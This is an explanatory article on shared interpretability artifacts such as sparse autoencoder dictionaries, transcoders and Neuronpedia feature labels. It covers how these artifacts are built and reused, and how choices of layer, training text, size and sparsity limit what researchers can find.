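# Shared interpretability artifacts as research infrastructure: public dictionaries, transcoders and feature labels, and how they fail

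## What are shared interpretability artifacts, and why do researchers reuse them?

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that studies the computations inside a neural network, not just its outputs. Researchers try to find out which internal quantities go with which concepts, and how those quantities combine into an answer. Much of this work starts from shared interpretability artifacts, which are objects that someone else has made and published. Examples include a catalogue of directions inside a particular language model, a file of short descriptions of what each direction seems to stand for, and a website where anyone can look up both.

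### Activations and neurons

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every stage it computes a list of numbers for that token, called an activation. The main site for activations is the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its contribution. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test case, a residual stream activation has 768 numbers; in many larger models it has several thousand. Attention components move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each token.

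Early researchers tried to read activations one neuron, or individual unit of the network, at a time. They found some neurons that tracked quotation marks or line lengths, but many others made no sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that people would consider unrelated. Such neurons are called polysemantic. The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents more concepts than it has numbers to hold them. A list of 768 numbers has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles to each other, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles, and a model can use them all as long as only a few are active at once. Each concept then lies along a direction that involves many neurons, and each neuron takes part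 in many concepts.

Superposition is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues point out. Polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and some recent work finds the MLP's wide hidden layer fairly readable without decomposing it. So although most of the field looks for directions instead of neurons, that choice could prove wrong.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

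A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It rebuilds each activation from a few entries out of a large set. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, give the two formulas, here in lighter notation:

f = σ(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

The encoder (the matrix E with its offset b) turns an activation x into f, a much longer list of strengths, and the function σ sets the weak entries to zero. The decoder (the matrix D with its offset c) adds up directions in proportion to those strengths to produce x̂, an approximate copy of x. Each column of D is a direction in the model's activation space, called a feature, and all the columns of one trained SAE together are its dictionary. A concept is whatever people say a feature stands for. Lieberum and colleagues call features "latents" to distinguish the learned direction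 from the concept it may or may not match.

The dictionary has many more features than the activation has numbers. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, released in early 2024, provides dictionaries of about 25,000 features each, or 32 for each of the 768 numbers in an activation.

Training adjusts E, D and the offsets to make this quantity small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

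The reconstruction term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The sparsity term ‖f‖₀ is the number of features with a strength above zero, and λ sets how much the reconstruction error must fall to justify one more active feature.

A made-up case shows the trade. Let the activation have three numbers, x = (3.5, 2.3, 1.2), let the decoder offset be zero, and let the dictionary include these features:

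- A = (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- B = (0.8, 0, 0.6)
- C = (0.71, −0.71, 0)

Suppose the encoder returns a strength of 3 for A, 2 for B and zero for everything else. The decoder computes 3A + 2B = (1.8, 2.4, 0) + (1.6, 0, 1.2) = (3.4, 2.4, 1.2). The copy is off by 0.1 in two places, so the squared error is 0.02. With λ = 0.1, the two active features add a penalty of 0.2, for a total of 0.22. Adding C at a strength of 0.14 would make the copy almost exact, but the third active feature would raise the total to 0.30. Using A alone, even at its best strength of 3.94, leaves a squared error of about 3.46. Training therefore favours using A and B despite the small error. Someone who looked up the texts on which A and B are active might then write that this token combines, say, legal language with the past tense.

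Dictionary makers differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. Training by gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of active features, because that count has no useful slope. Early SAEs therefore penalised the sum of the feature strengths, which also shrank them. TopK SAEs keep the k strongest features and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs, the type in Gemma Scope, learn a threshold for each feature and use an approximate slope for the count. Researchers report sparsity for all these methods as L0, the average number of features active on a token. In the GPT-2 small dictionaries, L0 ranges from about 12 at the first layer to 71 at the tenth.

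Training rewards accurate reconstructions that use few features. The loss does not measure whether those features are meaningful, but researchers have found that many of them look meaningful to people. Errors in the reconstructions worsen the model's predictions. When the developers of the GPT-2 small release replaced the real activations with reconstructions, the model's prediction loss rose from 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer.

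### Transcoders

An SAE describes what is present at one place in a network, but not how the next component transforms it. A transcoder describes that transformation because its input and target are different. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) defines a per-layer transcoder as a sparse dictionary that encodes an MLP's input and reconstructs that MLP's output. Its formulas match an SAE's, except that the reconstruction term compares the decoder's result with the MLP's output y instead of the input x.

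Transcoders make it easier to trace how features affect one another. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that if a researcher holds the attention patterns fixed, the direct connection between two transcoder features becomes linear, so the researcher can calculate how much one contributed to the other. Their release also includes skip transcoders, which add a linear path from input to output so that the features need to cover only what that path cannot.

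A cross-layer transcoder extends the transcoder across all of a model's layers. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Researchers train all its layers together. A single feature can then represent a concept that persists through ten layers, whereas per-layer transcoders might represent it ten times. Researchers use cross-layer transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of which features led to which others on a particular prompt.

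A full cross-layer transcoder can be much larger than the model it is trained on. By the formula Barez and colleagues give, one for Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per activation, would need about 64 billion parameters at 32 features per number, compared with 2.6 billion in the model itself. Cross-layer transcoders also reproduce a model's behavior imperfectly. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, researchers replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with its cross-layer reconstruction, and the top prediction then matched the original on only about half of the prompts.

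Researchers also disagree about how much a transcoder adds to the neurons it replaces. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) states in its full title that many transcoder features "are neurons in disguise".

### Making a public label

A trained dictionary is a file of numbers. Feature 6159, for example, has a direction and a threshold or rank, but no name. To be searchable, each feature needs a label, which is a short description in ordinary language. Because there can be millions of features, a language model nearly always writes the labels.

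1. Run a corpus. The maker passes a large body of text through the model and computes the strength of every feature at every token. To measure how often the features of Gemma Scope 2 are active, McDougall and colleagues used 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 51 million tokens.
2. Store the top examples. For each feature, software keeps the passages in which it was most active, with its strength at each token.
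3. Ask for a summary. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, describe the usual method: give the passages to a stronger language model and prompt it for a short statement of what they have in common.
4. Score the summary. This step is optional. McDougall and colleagues gave a model the explanation together with a shuffled set of passages, and had it sort those on which the feature is active from those on which it is not. Whether a good score means an accurate label is a question of its own.
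5. Publish. The label goes on a web page for that feature, beside the stored passages and the score. The page has an address made up of the model, the dictionary and the feature's number.

Some features in the early GPT-2 small dictionaries are easier to label than others. The dictionaries' makers describe one at layer 2 that raises the probability of presidents' first names, which is easy to label. They also describe one at layer 5 that is active on short stretches of text about whatever the speaker is giving thanks or apologising for. This is hard to put into words, and a summariser trying to be brief would probably shorten it to "gratitude" or "apologies". The makers also warned that pages built on top examples can be very misleading.

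People can write labels themselves, but only in limited numbers. Neuronpedia, now the main public database of labels, began with a role-playing game in which users wrote explanations of neurons. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. By March 2025 the site held over 50 million explanations. Writing that many at one minute each would take one person working full time more than 400 years.

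### What exists

In 2020 OpenAI released *Microscope*, an early catalogue of this kind, with images of what activates every significant layer and neuron in eight or nine commonly studied vision networks (the announcement gives both numbers). Each neuron had its own link, partly so that researchers could make clear which of five versions of one popular network they meant. Neel Nanda's Neuroscope did something similar for language models, with text instead of images.

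Johnny Lin started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, using OpenAI's data and code and data from Neuroscope. In early 2024 its focus shifted to dictionaries, and its intended audience changed from the public to researchers. When Lin released the code and data in March 2025, the export covered 11 models, over 60 million features and over 3 billion activation records, roughly 50 for each feature. Anyone can download the export, so a copy could outlive the site. Neuronpedia has since broadened again, and its *Introduction* lists 8.6 million MLP neurons in 10 models, tools for changing a model's output through its features, and a circuit tracer that draws attribution graphs in the browser.

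Companies have released most of the dictionaries. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in 2024, was the first open set to cover three sites in every layer of models as capable as Gemma 2 9B. He et al. released Llama Scope for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B the same year. The interpretability company Goodfire then released the dictionaries behind its commercial product in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. In December 2025, Gemma Scope 2 extended coverage to the raw and chat versions of the whole Gemma 3 family. Google DeepMind called it the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory to date.

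The major release of 2026 is Qwen-Scope, a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models. Neuronpedia (2026) has hosted it since May. The Qwen Team reports 14 groups of SAEs, each with one SAE per layer. The published layer counts and widths give a total of 544 dictionaries and about 37 million features.

| Year | Artifact | What it describes | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | OpenAI Microscope | Eight or nine vision networks | Every significant layer and neuron |
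| by 2023 | Neuroscope | Neurons of language models | – |
| 2023 on | Neuronpedia | 11 models by March 2025 | 60 million features, 50 million explanations, over 4 terabytes |
| 2024 | GPT-2 small residual SAEs | GPT-2 small, all 12 layers | 12 dictionaries of about 25,000 features |
| 2024 | Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, parts of 27B | Over 400 SAEs (2,000 counting sparsity levels), over 30 million features |
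| 2024 | Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | SAEs and transcoders |
| 2025 | Goodfire SAEs | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | – |
| 2025 | Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B | SAEs and transcoders on all layers, over 1 trillion parameters |
| 2026 | Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 544 SAEs, about 37 million features |

Individuals fill some of the gaps in the available artifacts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* uses cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B from one user's account, and per-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 from another's.

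### Why researchers reuse them

Reuse is common, though nobody has measured it across the whole field. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) sorted 138 studies by what the researchers did. In 64 studies, researchers used or compared existing dictionaries to describe what a model represents, and in 55 they did so to change a model's behaviour or build a system. None of these studies had building a dictionary as its main contribution. Many studies fall into both groups, so the two counts can't be added, but at least 64 of the 138 (46 percent) worked with an existing dictionary. Lamsiyah and colleagues chose the studies for a critical survey and warn against treating the counts as field-wide rates.

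The most obvious reason to reuse these artifacts is that making them takes so much computation and storage. To make Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20 percent as much computation as it took to train GPT-3, and they saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Activations take up so much space because every token of text becomes thousands of numbers at every site. For one site at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion tokens take about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues stored the activations because recomputing them even once would have cost at least ten times as much as storing them for 10 to 100 days. Google DeepMind's release note, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), puts that project's stored data at around 110 petabytes, about five times as much as the original's, and its trained parameters at over a trillion. Even for a single model, cross-layer transcoders take a lot of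 computation. The set for Gemma 2 9B took about 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, according to the figure that Barez and colleagues cite. That is about 160 days on a single chip.

Most university groups can't afford these sums, and Lieberum and colleagues gave that as their reason for publishing. A student could afford a private set of dictionaries for a small model, though. The makers of the GPT-2 small dictionaries needed about three hours to train one, and they put the cost of their earlier, slower recipe at perhaps ten dollars. The necessary skill is harder to come by. Within a day of the release, a reader found an error in the training code that the makers had missed. A group that downloads a dictionary avoids that kind of work but inherits any mistakes nobody has found yet.

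Even with enough money, outsiders could not remake some published dictionaries, because they lack the training data. The Qwen Team used in-house pretraining data, and Lieberum and colleagues used text from the same distribution as Gemma's training text. Outsiders can still train a different dictionary for the same model on other text.

Two dictionaries for the same model do not contain the same features. Barez and colleagues report that changing only the random seed, with the data and design held fixed, often leaves fewer than half of the features the same. A claim about a particular feature therefore applies to a particular dictionary. For example, when an English answer from a Qwen3 model slipped into Chinese, the Qwen Team found that a Chinese-language feature, number 6159, was strongly active, and suppressing it removed the Chinese text. Another group can check this directly only with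 the same dictionary. OpenAI had made the same argument for Microscope. A researcher might suppose that a car detector, numbered 4c:447, is built from a wheel detector and a window detector, and if all three have links, a sceptic can look at them in seconds.

Sharing a dictionary removes one source of disagreement between studies, but it does not by itself make them comparable. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss two groups who built text classifiers on public dictionaries for Gemma models and disagreed about whether SAE features help. Lamsiyah and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the choice of baseline, and note that a full explanation would require matching the model, data, feature selection and classifier as well.

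Researchers also reuse these artifacts because they are convenient. With SAELens, an open software library, they can load a Gemma Scope dictionary in a few lines of code by giving two names, one for the release and one for the layer and width. Neuronpedia's tools are easier still, since they run in a browser and need no graphics processor. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* also helps newcomers choose a dictionary, recommending those with 262,000 features and a medium L0 for most people who want to find features tied to a behaviour. It says that the course material of ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, will move to the new release, even though the Google DeepMind team has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

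Put together, these habits produce a chain of dependence:

model → dictionary → label → paper

In a typical case, Google publishes Gemma 2 2B, and a team at Google DeepMind trains a dictionary on its activations. Neuronpedia stores the top examples for each feature, and a language model from a third company writes the labels. A researcher elsewhere searches the labels for "deception", picks a feature from the results, experiments on it and writes a paper. The paper's conclusion depends on the model, the dictionary, the stored examples and the labels, none of which the researcher controls.

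A single paper can depend on several outside artifacts with different terms of use. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* lists four outside sets of transcoders among its materials: Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope, a set for Qwen 3, and a cross-layer set for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The first three have different open licences. The cross-layer set has no listed licence, and the paper uses it with its creator's permission. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* also relies on Qwen 3 transcoders that others made, which have 163,840 features each.

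Makers currently train and label a separate dictionary for every model. *SharedSAE* (September 2026) presents a method for training one dictionary across several language models, then attaching further models to it without changing the features or their existing descriptions. If the method works at scale, researchers could reuse each label across many models instead of repeating the work, but any error in a label would carry over to all of them.

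### The comparison with biology

Biologists have worked this way for much longer, using reference resources, which are shared collections that other researchers take as given. Examples include GenBank, the public archive of DNA sequences that the United States government has funded since 1982; reference genomes, the standard sequences against which laboratories line up their own samples; and databases that gather what is known about the genes of a single laboratory species, such as the fruit fly. Interpretability researchers have made this comparison themselves. OpenAI called the networks in Microscope "model organisms", and a former computational biologist who helped make the GPT-2 small dictionaries compared SAEs to DNA sequencing. In both fields, a few groups build a costly collection, software writes many of the descriptions, and other people publish work that relies on entries they have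 not checked. Biology has decades of records of the results, including how wrong descriptions spread and what happened to databases when their grants ended, while public SAE dictionaries are about three years old. The comparison is imperfect because two training runs on the same model can produce different sets of features, whereas a gene exists whether or not a database lists it.

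## How does the choice of a public dictionary limit what its users can find?

The maker of a public dictionary chooses the model and layer it describes, the text used to collect activations, the number of features, the sparsity and the training objective. Users can't change any of these without training a new dictionary. Each choice leaves out some concepts and distorts others. The gaps are easy to miss, because someone who searches the labels for a missing concept will often find a similar one and may mistake it for the one they wanted.

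### Model and layer

A dictionary can only describe what is present in the activations at its own layer. A model might detect at layer 25 that a question is a trick, use that information by layer 30, and carry no trace of it in later layers. A dictionary for layer 34 would then not show that the model had detected the trick.

Even well-funded teams train more dictionaries for some layers than for others. Lieberum and colleagues trained residual stream dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features for every layer of Gemma 2 2B. Only three of its 26 layers have a dictionary with a million features, and only layer 12 has dictionaries in four other sizes. They covered three of the 46 layers in Gemma 2 27B, the largest model.

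What a dictionary is good for also depends on the layer it was trained on. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, includes one for unlearning, in which researchers try to remove a body of knowledge from a model by suppressing features. The Gemma Scope dictionaries for the last layers tested (layer 19 of the 2B model and layer 31 of the 9B) scored close to zero at every size. Someone who had only those dictionaries might conclude that SAEs are useless for unlearning.

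Researchers tend to study the models and layers that have the most public dictionaries. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) studied how dictionaries' errors change with their size and sparsity. They concentrated on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B because those layers have the most dictionaries, and put other layers in an appendix. They left Llama 3.1 8B out of this analysis because Llama Scope offers only one sparsity level and two sizes per layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) also uses layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B to check its results on public dictionaries. Layer 12 is chosen because its dictionaries are available, which is no evidence that it is typical of the model's other 25 layers.

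Most Gemma Scope dictionaries are for base models, which predict text but have had no training as assistants. Google advises on the release page for its few chat-model dictionaries, *gemma-scope-9b-it-res*, that the base-model ones are often sufficient for the chat model too. This advice rests on a test in which Lieberum and colleagues replaced the 9B chat model's activations with reconstructions. A base-model dictionary raised the prediction loss only slightly more than one made for the chat model. The gap was wider when they compared how accurately the two dictionaries reconstructed the activations. They speculated that chat training adds some features that have little effect on the next token, but those could be exactly the features a safety researcher wants. Both dictionaries were also trained on the same pretraining documents, so the test could not show what training on real conversations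 would have added.

### Training text

A dictionary's training text determines which concepts appear often enough to get a feature. Lieberum and colleagues tested the Gemma Scope dictionaries on several parts of the Pile, a large public collection of text. The dictionaries did worst on Europarl, a multilingual set of parliamentary proceedings, probably because they were trained mostly on English text.

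Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, isolated the effect of the text. They trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Both had 32,768 features, saw 400 million tokens and used the same training settings. One learned from the Pile and the other from LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Each dictionary explained more of the variance, meaning the variation in the activations that its reconstructions reproduce, on the kind of text it had learned from:

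| Training text | Variance explained on conversations | Variance explained on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% |

The dictionaries differed much more on refusal, the concept Kissane and colleagues cared about, than the gap of six or seven points suggests. Earlier researchers had found a "refusal direction" in chat models by subtracting the average activations at the end of harmless requests from the average at the end of harmful ones. This gave Kissane and colleagues a known target. A single feature from the conversation dictionary approximated the refusal direction at least as well as 32 features from the Pile dictionary combined. One of the three Pile features that contributed most was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile dictionary did contain a feature for mentions of harm, such as the word "bomb". Kissane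 and colleagues guess that a dictionary trained on web text learns this broader concept because harmful text is common on the web, while harmful instructions to an assistant are rare.

They also trained SAEs on the base version of the model. A dictionary trained on the base model with conversations captured the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. For this concept, the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model, so Google's advice about base-model dictionaries seems less reliable for studying refusals. The size of the effect could differ elsewhere, since they tested one very small model, used an older SAE design, and trained only one SAE for each combination of model and dataset.

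*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) reports similar evidence from larger models. It compared SAEs trained only on medical text with Gemma Scope's SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The medical SAEs were trained on about 195,000 medical questions with answers, mostly from entrance exams, which came to roughly 50 million tokens. Gemma Scope's were trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens. On medical text, the medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20 percent more of the variance at every sparsity level, and the model's predictions degraded less when their reconstructions replaced its activations.

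The features also differed in kind. Examples from the medical dictionaries include infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and the hair cells of the inner ear, while examples from Gemma Scope on the same text include the word "often", forms of "get", and the articles "a" and "an". O'Neill and colleagues picked these examples, so they don't show how common each kind is. They also don't mention holding out any medical text for testing, so part of the specialised dictionaries' advantage may come from being tested on their training text. I expect some advantage would remain on new text, because Kissane and colleagues' results show the same pattern.

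### Number of features

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) measured how a dictionary's size affects which concepts it includes. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. To check for a concept, they gave the model a prompt ending with it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active features on the last token. Claude described those features, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 percent of them.

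Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The team chose 100 to 200 single-word concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each word occurred in text similar to the SAEs' training data. A dictionary became more than 50 percent likely to include a concept at a frequency slightly lower than 1/N, where N is the number of alive features, meaning those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. By this test, about 2 percent of the features in the smallest dictionary were dead, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest, so the 34-million-feature dictionary had only about 12 million alive features.

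A concept that occurs once in 4 million tokens probably has no feature in the smallest dictionary but probably has one in the largest. The smallest dictionary has about 1.03 million alive features, so its threshold is a little under one occurrence in 1.03 million tokens, and the concept is roughly four times too rare. The largest dictionary's threshold is a little under one in 12 million, so the concept is about three times as common as it needs to be.

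This rule comes from one layer of one model, so it may not hold exactly for others. If it did hold for Gemma Scope, a dictionary of 16,000 features would have about even odds of including a concept that comes up once in 16,000 tokens, or about every 40 pages of an ordinary book. A dictionary of 262,000 features would have the same odds of including a concept that comes up about once in two novels. A researcher looking for one particular kind of fraud probably wouldn't find it in the smaller dictionary.

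A dictionary can represent a concept without having a single feature for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. Someone who searched the labels for "New York City" would still find nothing.

Larger dictionaries help, but not all of their extra features are new. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* reports an experiment that added features from a 32,000-feature Gemma Scope dictionary, one at a time, to a 16,000-feature one. Features unlike any in the smaller dictionary (cosine similarity below 0.4) tended to improve the reconstruction, while the rest tended to make it worse because they mostly duplicated existing features. Computation also limits how large a dictionary can be. By Templeton and colleagues' reasoning, a dictionary would need around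 a billion alive features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. *Domain-specific SAEs* quotes their warning that finding every feature would take much more computation than training the model itself.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is the part of the activation that the features fail to reproduce. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65 percent of the variance, which leaves up to 35 percent in the error. No feature represents the error, so it has no labels and users can't search it, although the model still uses it. O'Neill and colleagues cite a test on GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million features. When GPT-4 ran on the reconstructions, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10 percent as much computation.

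The error could be noise, or it could contain concepts that the dictionary lacks. Engels and colleagues tested this by using linear regression to predict the error from the activation. They fitted the regression on 150,000 activations and checked it on another 97,000. They could predict a large part of the error, which suggests that it contains directions the dictionary could have learned but didn't.

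Error can also be predictable because a dictionary shrinks the activations it reconstructs. If it rebuilt every activation at 90 percent of its original length, the error would be exactly a tenth of the activation, and a regression would predict it perfectly. But O'Neill and colleagues found almost no such shrinkage in Gemma Scope. They also found that their medical dictionaries left a smaller and less predictable error on medical text. These results are consistent with the idea that some of Gemma Scope's error consists of medical concepts it lacked the capacity to represent.

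### What training rewards

Training a dictionary to use few active features can split what people regard as one concept into several features, an effect called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. A larger dictionary can replace a general feature with several specific ones, each of which fits its own texts more closely and still counts as only one active feature. A researcher who suppresses one of the eleven and sees little change might wrongly conclude that San Francisco plays no part in the model's answer.

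Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the general feature is still there but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "snake". Training penalizes each active feature, and adding the "begins with S" direction to the "snake" feature can avoid one of the two penalties on "snake". The reconstruction is just as accurate, but the S feature no longer activates on that word. Its top examples all begin with S, so its label looks right, but anyone who uses it to detect such words will miss "snake".

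*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) shows mathematically that both effects follow from the training objective. In an ideal solution, no feature is active only when some other feature is also active. A "snake" feature beside a complete "begins with S" feature would break that rule, because every use of "snake" would activate both. The splitting or disappearance of a broad concept is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. The proofs concern an idealised version of dictionary learning and ignore differences between SAE designs. In tests on real SAEs, the conditions held on the training text but failed increasingly on text less like it.

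Dictionary makers can reduce absorption by changing the training objective. Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope 2 with a version of Matryoshka loss, which requires smaller subsets of the features to reconstruct the model's activations reasonably well on their own. This protects general features from being absorbed by more specific ones, but it does not help with concepts that are poorly suited to single directions.

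In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that activations for concepts such as temperature, age, colour and the days of the week lie along smooth curves or surfaces in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation gradually from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output changed gradually too. SAEs tend to cover such a curve with many overlapping features, each responding to part of it. A user who reads the labels one by one sees several narrow detectors and no sign that they belong together.

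### Sparsity

A dictionary's L0, the average number of features active on each token, can change what the features mean as well as how much detail they give.

In an invented example, two concepts, P and Q, have perpendicular directions of length 1. P occurs alone on 40 percent of tokens, Q occurs alone on 20 percent, and both occur together on the other 40 percent. The dictionary has room for two features.

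If only one feature may be active at a time, a dictionary of P and Q has to drop one concept whenever both occur, for a squared error of 1 on those tokens and 0.4 on average. A dictionary of P and a blend halfway between P and Q exactly rebuilds every token where P occurs, with or without Q. Its error is 0.5 when Q occurs alone, or 0.1 on average, so training favors the blend. If two features may be active, P and Q rebuild every token exactly, so training favors them instead. The model and the text are the same in both cases, but the stricter dictionary has no feature for Q. When Q occurs alone, the blend is active, which wrongly suggests that P is present too.

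Chanin and colleagues argue that dictionaries trained at the wrong sparsity learn wrong features in this way, by mixing concepts that tend to occur together. Bhalla and colleagues found a similar effect in synthetic data built from known curved shapes in 128 dimensions, with four of them active at once. They trained SAEs with 512 features at different sparsity levels, and the SAEs captured the shapes best when about four features were active. When fewer were active, the same features responded to unrelated shapes, and when more were active, many of the features on each point were redundant. In a real language model, nobody knows how many concepts are active on a token, so dictionary makers can't set the sparsity to match.

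### The "canonical" dictionaries

Gemma Scope has so many versions that most users need some way to pick one. The quick-start code for SAELens loads a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B under the name "layer_12/width_16k/canonical". Here "canonical" means that, among the versions for that layer and size, this one has the average L0 closest to 100, though a newcomer could easily read it as "best" or "officially correct". The people who set the rule expected such dictionaries to be reasonably useful for most tasks. The rule is not based on how accurate or interpretable the features are.

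The rule for choosing among versions of a dictionary can make a large difference. For layer 12, Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* repository includes versions of the million-feature dictionary with an L0 of 19, 26, 58, 107 and 207.

Neuronpedia's page for this dictionary, *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-1m*, shows the version with 107 active features per token. That is more than five times as many as in the version with 19, and by the argument above, some of those features may stand for different things.

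Other defaults differ. The Neuronpedia demo that Lieberum and colleagues link to uses layer 20, 16,000 features and an L0 of 71. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind recommends the medium L0, which is between 30 and 60. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, labelled residual stream dictionaries for Gemma whose L0 was mostly in the 30s at the smaller size. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses 16,384 features and an L0 of 10 to 20, and describes its materials as "the interpretability stack practitioners actually use". These figures come from different models and aren't strictly comparable, but a range from 10 to 100 gives little reason to think the field has found the right value. Lieberum and colleagues noted in 2024 that there was no agreed measure of dictionary quality.

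Some findings do not depend on the default dictionary. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* repeats its main analysis with other dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, and the result holds. That check is possible because Google published many versions, and a paper that uses only the canonical one could run it too with little extra work.

The papers that settled on layer 12 show that availability can steer research, but nobody seems to have published a count of which models and dictionaries papers use, so the overall influence of these defaults is unknown. Download figures would be a rough substitute, but Hugging Face, which hosts the files, does not track them for Google's chat-model dictionaries.

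### Reference genomes and neglected genes

Geneticists call a similar problem reference bias. To read a person's DNA, a laboratory usually breaks it into short fragments, reads them, and uses software to find each one's best match in a reference genome. A fragment with the same variant as the reference matches perfectly. A fragment with a different variant already has a mismatch, so a few reading errors can lead the software to discard or misplace it. Suppose a person has two versions of a gene and the laboratory reads 50 fragments of each. If the software loses 10 of the fragments that differ from the reference, the second version appears in 40 of 90 fragments, or 44 percent, when its true share is half. If the reference lacks a stretch of DNA altogether, the software has no correct place to put fragments from it.

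A dictionary similarly uses its features to express whatever parts of an activation resemble them, and leaves the rest in the error. Biologists have responded to the limits of a single reference genome by building pangenomes, which contain sequences from many people. The nearest equivalent for interpretability would be a set of dictionaries trained on different kinds of text, although their features would not align as neatly as stretches of DNA do.

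The second biological case concerns where researchers choose to look. Stoeger and colleagues (2018) found that they could largely predict how much scientists had published about a human gene from basic properties that made it easy to study with older methods. Many genes with strong links to disease had received little attention. Haynes and colleagues (2018) found that annotations were spread very unequally across genes. Researchers tended to follow up richly annotated genes instead of those with the strongest molecular evidence, and this work added more annotations to genes that already had many.

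Public dictionaries can lead to the same cycle. Layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B has the most dictionaries, so researchers test new methods there, and later researchers have results to compare with only at that layer. A feature with a clear label is also easier to find and write about than one without. Biologists can list which of the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes nobody studies, but no one has a list of the concepts in a language model, so no one can say what share of them a dictionary omits.

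### Comparable results, and training one's own

Defenders of shared dictionaries can reply that an imperfect standard is better than none. Two groups that use the same dictionary can compare results feature by feature, and *SAEBench* could compare sizes and layers only because a common set existed. This is a good defence for positive findings, because if suppressing a feature changes the model's behaviour, that result stands whatever else the dictionary lacks. It is weaker for negative findings, because ten groups that search the same dictionary for a concept and fail to find it have in effect made only one observation.

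Users can also train their own dictionaries, and for a narrow subject this can take relatively little data. O'Neill and colleagues used 49 million training tokens, about an eightieth of the number used for the smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries. Kissane and colleagues found that a dictionary trained on 100 million tokens of chat instructions, without the replies, reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on 400 million tokens of the Pile. *Domain-specific SAEs* proposes starting from a general dictionary and adding what a narrow subject needs. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* shares alternative dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 that load through SAELens, so users can check whether a finding holds under a different training objective without training anything themselves.

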